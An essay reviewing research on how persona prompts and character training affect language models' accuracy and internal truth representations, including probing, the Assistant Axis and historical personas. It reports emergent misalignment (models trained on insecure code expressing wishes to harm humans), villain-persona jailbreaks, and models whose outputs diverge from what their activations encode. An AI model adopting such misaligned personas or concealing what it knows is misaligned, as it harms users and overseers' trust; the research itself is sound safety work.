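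Such a loss cannot explain why a model told to be a toddler does worse than one told to be a layperson. Three other explanations make different predictions, both for assistants and for base models, which have had no assistant training.

| Explanation | Prediction for an assistant | Prediction for a base model |
|---|---|---|
| The default assistant is already near its best | Expert roles add little | Signs of expertise help, because the default is a typical writer |
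| The model feigns ignorance on request | Low-knowledge roles lower accuracy, but traces of the knowledge remain | A bare request does little, but text by ignorant people brings out their usual errors |
| The prompt changes only the tone | Wording and stated confidence change, accuracy does not | The same |

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) directly supports the tone explanation. The researchers asked Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate how many of ten science questions they would get right, and separately to answer the questions. The models gave higher estimates when told to be experts and lower ones when told to be laypeople, but their accuracy stayed much the same.

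Models can fail to act ignorant even when asked more explicitly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), Balog and Bakken used 750 reading questions that Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 had answered with 68.7% accuracy. They asked six models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11, and warned that such a pupil "may not always answer correctly". The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, so the role can't have lowered any model's score by more than 4.4 points. But the answers were in the passages, and pretending to misread a passage may be harder than pretending to have forgotten chemistry.

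Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that the largest Llama and Gemma models tended to be more accurate when their role had more education, on between 51% and 88% of tasks. Tone alone can't account for this result or for the effect of the toddler prompt, because in both cases the role changed which answers the models gave.

Feigned ignorance explains these losses better. In the role of an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The same model answers such questions when it has no role, so at least some of the lost accuracy comes from unwillingness to answer. The wording of the prompts also supports this explanation, since asking the model to play the child who mixes things up or the toddler with a theory about the moon is close to telling it to make mistakes.

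If the ignorance is feigned, the knowledge should still affect other answers. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five recent models from OpenAI and Google. The models played characters who were told they had never heard of some obscure but real thing, such as psyllium husk, a dietary supplement. Two of the models were also asked whether they knew such items, and neither claimed to in any of its 96 answers. Yet on a seven-point scale, the characters rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher on average than invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". Some of the gap may come from how the names sound. But real household chemicals with documented hazards scored 0.57 points lower than their invented counterparts, as we would expect if the facts were influencing the ratings.

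A model can even need to know something in order to pretend convincingly that it doesn't. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulated students, gives the example of a pupil who wrongly takes the simple average of two speeds. To predict that error, a model has to know how to calculate average speed and where this pupil goes wrong.

The assistant being near its best would also explain the other half of the asymmetry, the lack of gains from expert roles. Post-training already rewards accurate answers, so "expert" may describe the speaker the model would imitate anyway. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained from expert roles but its successor did not, and Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, thinks roles matter less today than when chatbots first appeared. One pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, though. Even a model near its best can have accuracy left to gain. Meincke also says that a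 model may answer a hard question correctly in only a few of 25 or 30 attempts. It can therefore sometimes give a better answer than usual, but calling it an expert does not make it do so more often.

### Models without assistant training

Base models are useful for testing this because they have not yet been trained to favour a well-informed speaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an experiment on Codex, an OpenAI model that continues computer code. The researchers placed three solved problems before each new one, with solutions that were either correct or contained subtle bugs common in real code. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. With no examples, it also wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of, as we would expect if it imitates a typical programmer by default.

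In some trials of the same experiment, the prompt included a comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. This is close to an expert prompt, and it helped only a little. That makes sense for a model that predicts text, because good code is stronger evidence of a good programmer than a comment anyone could write. Joshi and colleagues found that including 20 true answers in a prompt made Alpaca more truthful, which also suggests that examples work better than a label.

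Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested whether a claim of expertise improved translation by two sizes of GPT-3, neither trained as an assistant. One prompt only labelled the French phrase and the space for its English translation. The other contained the words "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The second prompt raised the smaller model's score from 23.5 to 26.5, but the larger model's score fell from 33.3 to 32.9. The test covered one language pair and one wording of the claim, so it shows at most that such a claim can help a weak model.

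Gao and colleagues put web addresses before their prompts, which also indicate who is writing. When they chose a suitable address for each of ten tests, the average score of an ordinarily pretrained model went from 55.7% to 55.8%. These prompts already contained five solved examples, so the address may have had little to add. The model that had seen addresses throughout most of its training responded more strongly, and the asymmetry was reversed, with a good source helping more than a bad one hurt. On four tests without examples, the trivia site's address raised this model's accuracy by an average of about 3.5 points, while 4chan's lowered it by about 1.7. Even if format explains part of the gain, we would expect this pattern if the model's default was an average web page.

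There is less evidence on how base models imitate people who know little. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), simulated members of the public answered general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. Larger models with more alignment training gave answers too accurate to be human. In the most extreme case, most of the simulated people got all ten answers exactly right. But model size and alignment training increased together, so the result does not show which was responsible.

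Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) think assistant training is only part of the problem. They write in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that, in their experience, base models also struggle to "unknow" things to suit a character. These models reproduce many of the false beliefs and faulty methods typical of real people, but usually less often than real people do. Kang and colleagues give no figures for this, but if they are right, even a model trained only to imitate human text makes its ignorant characters too well informed.

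## Does playing a character change what a model knows, or only what it says?

Kang and colleagues report that a model's ignorant characters are too well informed. If so, the model probably keeps its information while it plays someone who lacks it. Its answers alone cannot show whether it has lost the information, because it may give ignorant answers while still having it. Researchers have therefore compared a model's activations in different roles. Some have mapped how the activations differ between roles, and others have checked whether they still distinguish true statements from false ones when the character does not.

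### How a model arranges its characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions under each of five prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each role. A judge model rated how fully each answer took on the role. The researchers discarded answers that did not take it on at all, then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers to get vectors for each role.

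They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first component ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan lay towards one end, and the consultant, the evaluator and the reviewer towards the other. The model's everyday assistant character lay almost at the extreme of the consultant's end, but nearer the middle on the other components.

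Lu and colleagues used this finding to build a direction they call the Assistant Axis. They took the model's average activation when it answers as its usual assistant and subtracted its average activation over all the roles it fully played. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The base version of Gemma produced nearly identical components when it processed the same answers, so the arrangement probably arose during pretraining.

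Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. Told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it in China. After steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma produced mystical prose when steered further.

Steering towards the assistant end made models harder to jailbreak, which means to trick into giving harmful answers, in this case by assigning them a villainous character. But constant steering may damage a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues devised activation capping, which acts only when the score falls below a floor, τ:

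h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and h·v is the score. Suppose the floor is 2.0. If an activation scores 1.2, the bracket equals −0.8, so the formula adds 0.8 times v and raises the score to 2.0. If it scores 2.5, the smaller of 0.5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

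Lu and colleagues did not show that any component tracks accuracy. Their four tests included MMLU-Pro and school mathematics problems, but only to check that capping did not harm performance. Some settings raised a few scores slightly, which is weak evidence of a better-informed persona. The researchers named the second and later components from the roles at each end, and they acknowledge that a rigorous interpretation would need steering experiments and quantitative tests.

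Their method was also unlikely to find a component for accuracy, because they chose questions that would bring out a character's personality, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, and these have no correct answer. Consultants presumably know more than ghosts, but they also write differently, so a difference between them could reflect either knowledge or style. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with personality traits in place of roles, the assistant's end of the first component had traits such as "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm". Gemma's second component looks more like a scale of learning, since it runs from the chef, the bartender and the amateur to the theorist and the synthesizer. But Lu and colleagues interpret it as running from informal to systematic style, so on this evidence the map shows professional manner.

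The same limit applies when a model's character changes without anyone requesting it. Anthropic reports that long conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved the models steadily away from the assistant end, while conversations about coding kept them near it. Models far from that end gave more harmful answers, but the researchers did not measure whether they also gave more incorrect ones.

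In ordinary chats, the components that separate characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Characters may also differ mainly in the later layers. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, gave three smaller models statements typical of people with particular politics, ethics or personalities. The activations for different personas differed strongly only in the final third of the layers. Both results are consistent with some factual information staying the same when a model changes character, though neither study looked for such information.

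### The assistant as one character among many

Marks and colleagues use the term "persona selection model" for the hypothesis that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. They count the Assistant Axis as evidence because a similar axis exists in base models, where it represents helpful human characters.

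The hypothesis predicts that each training answer acts as evidence about what sort of character would give it, and that training makes the assistant more like that character. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Models trained to write insecure code for people who had asked for ordinary code began to express a wish to harm humans. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training also makes the assistant more malicious. When the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, the same answers don't have this effect, because a helpful programmer would give them too.

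Marks and colleagues also distinguish a character's errors from its author's. If a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have written the mistake deliberately or may not know the right figure. They suggest that when an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", the underlying model probably doesn't know the number either. A better-informed character could correct only the deliberate kind of mistake.

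The hypothesis's proponents are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains, and one of their own experiments shows a difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide what to ask. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In tests of this kind, the base model behind it typically gave each side about 50%. The toss was in the user's message, so the assistant's preferences had affected the prediction of text that the assistant doesn't write. Training a character can evidently change more than what that character says, so it is worth checking whether it also changes what information the model has.

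### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's activations still contain the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They used 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with its own kind of error. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "23 + 45 = 78" true and "23 + 45 = 68" false. In another set, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital. They trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models.

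They considered three hypotheses about what happens inside such a model:

- **Context-dependent knowledge.** The activations contain only the current character's answer, so Alice's answer is missing while the model plays Bob.
- **Context-independent knowledge.** The activations contain both characters' answers, whichever of them the model is playing.
- **The "chameleon" hypothesis.** The activations always contain the truth, or the view of some typical speaker, and the model adjusts it to suit the character.

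If the first hypothesis held, no one could read the truth from a model playing an untruthful character. The other two give more reason for hope, but the chameleon's central view would help only if it belonged to a truthful speaker.

The researchers fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model is about to give the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the truth or the model's output. On Bob's prompts the two differ, so a probe that detects the truth will still give Alice's answers, while one that detects the model's output will switch to Bob's.

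Probes from the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, while some from later layers switched to tracking the model's output. This fits Cintas and colleagues' observation that personas diverge in the late layers. Probes fitted to Bob's answers also did not start tracking the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. This is some evidence that the model represents both answers regardless of context, like the true and false answers that Joshi and colleagues decoded from their small arithmetic model.

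Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling, the floor and each method's score are AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method used contrast pairs, which give the probe the activations for both possible answers to a question, and it recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

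In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap (calculated from unrounded scores). This test resembles the situation in which people would most want such a probe, where they can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. The same method recovered 92% of the gap for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% for school science questions. Varying the wording of the prompts reduced the share recovered only slightly, from 87% to 83% on the model Mistral 7B.

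The model's activations also differed when it played Bob, the character who makes errors. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions used the pattern of probe scores across layers to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Activations may therefore also reveal when a model's output deserves less trust.

The main limitation is that the researchers trained the errors into the models. Bob is a name attached to a simple rule, which the models learned through fine-tuning that changed few of their parameters. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters instead, the share recovered in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. There was also little else competing with the two characters for space in the activations. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that a base model carries a representation of what Jennifer Aniston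 knows through most of the text it processes. A character learned from ordinary text may therefore work differently from Bob.

### Historical characters and the errors of their time

Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 historical personas of that more natural kind: ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Niccolò Machiavelli, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). For Darwin, the claim about the aether is era-believed and "the Sun orbits the Earth" is era-false. Because all the statements are false, a score should separate the two groups if it tracks the character's opinion, but not if it tracks truth.

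The researchers brought out each persona in four ways:

- **Prompting.** A system prompt described the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- **Examples.** The prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name.
- **Persona fine-tuning.** The model trained on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training.** The model learned to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's outlook over its own usual answers, and then trained on descriptions of itself in character.

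For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment. The resulting version of Llama 3.3 70B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time, while the original gave none.

Sturgeon and colleagues measured truth with a linear probe trained on plain true and false statements. They scaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, which makes a shift of +0.05 a twentieth of the way from false to true. They also tested whether the model would defend a false claim after asserting it. They challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and a judge model decided whether it defended the claim. A separate question tested whether the model would reason as if the claim were true. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

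| Training | Movement toward "true" | False claims defended | Later reasoning consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three movements ranked in the same order on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, at +0.04, +0.089 and +0.15. The fine-tuned Llama stayed in character in 98.4% of its answers to questions about its identity, so a failure to play the character does not explain the small effect of persona fine-tuning. After that training, falsehoods that people of the era believed still scored only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims they accepted that are true today.

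The fine-tuned models usually backed down when challenged, and they could do so without leaving their role. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a model playing Darwin asserted that the aether carries light, then admitted that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the model may have backed down partly to stay in character. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted. The probe also predicted which false claims a model would defend. The share defended rose from about 7% for claims scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for claims scoring one standard deviation above.

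The movements in the table are not strictly comparable. The emergent misalignment figure was measured at layer 56, on statements that deny or defend historical atrocities. The character training figure was measured at layer 30 and is the difference between how far era-believed and era-false statements moved. At layer 56 that difference is +0.201, which is probably the safer figure, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that around layer 30 of Llama, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format.

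The defence rates also differ in what they cover. The 56% for emergent misalignment is an average over 13 topics, including ordinary facts, and the misaligned models defended false claims even on topics where their truth scores had barely moved. Character training produced slightly more defence than emergent misalignment but moved the truth scores less. How often a model defends false claims is therefore a poor guide to how far its truth scores have shifted.

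Prompting and examples had a subtler effect. At layer 30, scores fell for every kind of statement, including simple truths, but they fell least for era-believed ones. At layer 56, the prompt raised the scores of era-believed statements by 0.86 relative to era-false ones. This figure is in the probe's raw units, so it cannot be compared with those in the table. The character's opinions scored higher relative to other falsehoods, but the probe still did not score them as true.

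Part of this advantage remained when the examples described the wrong character. In one comparison on Llama, examples from the character's own life gave an advantage of 0.88, examples from the other characters' lives gave 0.67, and encyclopedia facts gave about 0.35. On Qwen, only examples from the character's own life gave a positive result. Biographical examples may therefore be enough to shift Llama, the larger model, towards old-fashioned beliefs, whoever they describe.

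Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe that separated era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy. Its cosine with the truth probe was −0.003. A low cosine is weak evidence in so many dimensions, but the truth probe's scores also suggest that the two probes measure different things. With no persona, the truth probe gave the two groups similar averages of −1.10 and −0.97, and gave +0.41 to claims that are true today and that the character would have accepted. The model can therefore represent which errors belong to an era, even though its truth scores for them are similar to those for other errors.

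### Reading knowledge without finding the right character

If correct information survives a change of character, a researcher may not need to have the model play its best-informed character to get it. A probe could read the information while the model plays Bob, Darwin or anyone else. The quirky models support this idea for simple errors, and the historical personas support it for prompts and persona fine-tuning. The idea is harder to support in the cases where truth scores did move. The model may have lost the information, the training may have changed the direction that represents truth, or the score may partly reflect whether the model endorses a claim.

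Emergent misalignment changed the truth direction much more than persona fine-tuning did. A truth probe fitted to the misaligned Llama had a cosine of only 0.58 with the original, compared with 0.97 at layer 30 after persona fine-tuning. This rotation does not explain the movement of the scores, because the movement on statements that denied historical atrocities grew from +0.29 to +0.48 when Sturgeon and colleagues used the original probe and scale. The amount of training does not explain it either. With 7,049 training examples each, scores moved by +0.17 for a model trained to play Ada Lovelace and by +0.44 for a misaligned one.

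However, the movement was concentrated in certain topics. Among false statements, denials of atrocities moved by +0.29, praise for the people behind them by +0.27 and conspiracy theories by +0.16. Simple factual errors, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", moved by only +0.01. Refitted probes separated true statements from false ones about as well in the misaligned models as in the originals, so the training had not erased factual information in general.

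Endorsement could explain part of the shift. "Adolf Hitler was a visionary leader" is a judgement as well as a claim about history, and a model may score it higher because it has learned to endorse it. But Holocaust denial is factually false, and it belongs to the topic that shifted most. On this topic, the training seems to have changed how the model represents facts, not only what it says. Still, a shift of +0.29 is less than a third of the distance between the average false statement and the average true one.

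The result for character training is harder to interpret because it depends on the probe. All three figures in the table below come from layer 56 of Llama, and each shows how far era-believed statements moved relative to era-false ones.

| Probe | Scale | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +0.04 |
| Original | Reset using true and false statements in the trained model | +0.39 |
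| Refitted to the trained model | Reset in the same way | +0.201 |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the shift is real and that the lowest figure comes from a scale that no longer fits the model. To test whether the refitted probe had only learned to recognise the topic, they also removed from the activations the direction that separates era-believed from era-false statements. On Llama, 61% of the shift remained. The change in behaviour is easier to see. Compared with the original model, the character-trained Llama was 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that its characters would not have accepted.

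A higher score for a falsehood does not show that the model has lost the true answer. The quirky models contained two incompatible answers at once, and a character-trained model might too. To check, one could fit a probe to such a model in cases where it still answers truthfully, then apply the probe to questions the model now answers in character, as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice and Bob. Sturgeon and colleagues did not run that test, so their results do not show whether a model has lost a fact or learned to give more weight to its opposite.

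When a model plays a character because of a prompt or light fine-tuning, the choice of character seems to matter less than the choice of probe and layer. After heavier training, a researcher may need to refit the probe or at least reset its scale, and both require statements already known to be true or false.

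## How is a truth direction found, and how far does it carry over?

Some methods, such as contrast-consistent search, look for a truth direction without labels, but most start from statements that researchers already know to be true or false. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect true and false statements on several topics.
2. Choose a token and a layer, run the model on each statement, and record the activation at that point.
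3. Subtract the average activation, so that the scores centre on zero.
4. Fit a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones.
5. Test the direction on a topic left out of the fitting.

Each choice along the way can build something other than truth into the direction.

### What each choice builds in

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, took most of their statements from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. They turned a row into a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and used a value from another row to make a false one, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The two sentences have the same form, so a probe can't separate them by grammar.

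Matching the sentences does not remove every confound. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers can only use sentences whose truth they are sure of, and such sentences have other things in common. A probe would do just as well on these sentences if it detected ones that are true and widely believed, true and easy to check online, or true and written like Wikipedia.

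The choice of token matters too. To choose one, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran a model on two prompts. One ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and the other asked the same about Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". Copying activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect, so they read activations at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself, with statements ending in "China" forming a cluster whether or not they were true.

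Researchers then have two common ways to fit the direction. The difference in means is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages for true and false statements. A logistic probe, which gives an activation h the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), adjusts the weights w to maximise

Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The sum is highest when true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0.

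The two methods can give different directions even with perfect labels. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, with true statements at (3, 2) and (−1, −2) and false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Making a false statement true adds 2 to the first number, while changing the topic moves both numbers. The difference in means is (2, 0), which matches the change from false to true. But it classifies poorly, because the true statement at (−1, −2) scores −2 along it, lower than the false one at (1, 2), which scores 2.

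A logistic probe converges to a multiple of (1, −1), which gives both true statements a score of 1 and both false ones −1. It separates them perfectly by cancelling out the topic, but it points 45 degrees away from the direction in which truth shifts a statement.

Marks and Tegmark fitted a difference-in-means direction and a logistic regression direction to statements about cities, then added each to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference-in-means direction moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements. The logistic direction moved them only 13% of the way, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction matches the one the model uses.

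### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is itself a small learning machine, so it may succeed by memorising its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this, using probes that label words with their part of speech. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label in every sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They then calculate

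selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost no accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

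Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check on a more flexible probe, a neural network with three hidden layers. It reached 86.4% accuracy on its training statements with real labels and 62.5% with shuffled labels, so memorisation alone does not explain its success.

A probe can have high selectivity without detecting truth. Suppose the true sentences in a collection are also the formal ones. A probe that detects only formality will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. For truth, then, Barez and colleagues go too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question.

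A control that preserves the suspected confound is more informative. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Early activations help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which leaves any advantage from position intact. The real probes still beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. An equivalent control for a truth probe would shuffle the true and false labels separately among formal and informal sentences.

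Control tasks can also make a good probe look bad. A method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective method in the comparison. Activations contain information about the current word, so a high control score may partly reflect the activations and not just the probe's capacity.

### The trouble with "not"

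Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy at the middle layer averaged 83%, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. The same kind of probe, fitted to OPT-6.7b, was less reliable on 245 statements generated by OPT. At the best layer, it was 64% accurate with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 71% accurate with a stricter one.

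Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger LLaMA model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". One probe was 82% accurate on scientific facts but 37% on their negations, and five of the six probes did worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts from 37% to only 57%.

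A probe that does worse than guessing must be tracking something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". The table gives illustrative values for truth and association.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
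| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

If activations held just these two numbers, the difference in means would be (2, 2) for the plain statements and (2, −2) for the negated ones. These directions are at right angles, even though truth changes the first number by the same amount in both cases. Fitting all four statements together cancels the association and gives (2, 0). If the model had not yet computed whether each statement is true, the first number would always be zero and the two differences would be opposites, (0, 2) and (0, −2). A probe fitted to plain statements would then rank the false statement above the true one in every negated pair, giving an AUROC of 0.

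Marks and Tegmark found patterns like these in real models. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for negated statements, and fitting a probe to both kinds improved its accuracy on other topics. For statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller, the directions were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but the same in LLaMA-2-70B. In both models, probes fitted to these comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary, an unrelated subject.

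Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes merely detected likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the statement false. Truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some collections where the correlation was negative, so the truth directions must reflect more than plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

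*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failures on negation with two directions. As Poulis and colleagues describe them, a general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated, while a polarity direction classifies plain statements correctly but negated ones incorrectly. The two directions correspond to the two columns of the table.

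### From recalling a fact to working one out

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other models, using statements that take more and more steps to check.

| What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Handle a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
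| Combine two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Check two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Count among five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Count two countries among six cities | Of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin and Boston, exactly two are German and one is Greek. |
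| Do one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Do two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Do three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

For the first four tasks, a probe trained on the task itself became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. For the other tasks, such probes worked only in later layers, and often less well. The decline in the counting tasks began once the list had three cities, whereas with two the model can check each city without counting.

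A probe fitted to plain facts was nearly perfect on them from layer 4. But on negated facts its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. It worked on both only from the middle layers onwards.

The two directions described by Bürger and colleagues account for the change. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer they had analysed, each explained about a third. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. The pair therefore seems to be specific to one stage of the model's processing. A researcher who tested only plain statements at layer 7 would find a direction that appeared to track truth very well but mostly tracked polarity.

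Even in late layers, the directions did not carry over to every task. At layer 25, the probe fitted to plain facts worked on negated facts, pairs of facts and lists of two cities, but much less well on longer lists. A probe fitted to two-city lists scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe fitted to five-city lists scored 0.82 on them, so the activations contained usable information about the longer lists that the two-city probe did not capture. In arithmetic, a probe fitted to problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

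The results on the hardest tasks are weaker evidence. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a probe may fail on statements with three operations because the model has not worked out the result. The harder statements are also longer, and length alone could affect a probe.

Adding an instruction also changed the directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three simplest tasks, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones, although differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Some probes also carried over better with an instruction. The probe fitted to two operations worked poorly on simple facts without one, but its average AUROC on them was 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, it was mainly the probes fitted to the counting tasks that improved.

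One possible explanation is that a model about to answer a question represents its answer in much the same way whatever the subject, and the probe detects the upcoming "yes" or "no". A control experiment by Poulis and colleagues fits this explanation. When they kept the question but removed "Answer", the directions went back to nearly what they had been without an instruction. A direction that tracks the upcoming answer would be less useful for finding knowledge that the model does not express.

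### Several directions or one?

Researchers have also trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to questions are correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes for a model's errors carried over mainly between tasks that need similar skills. They concluded that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness.

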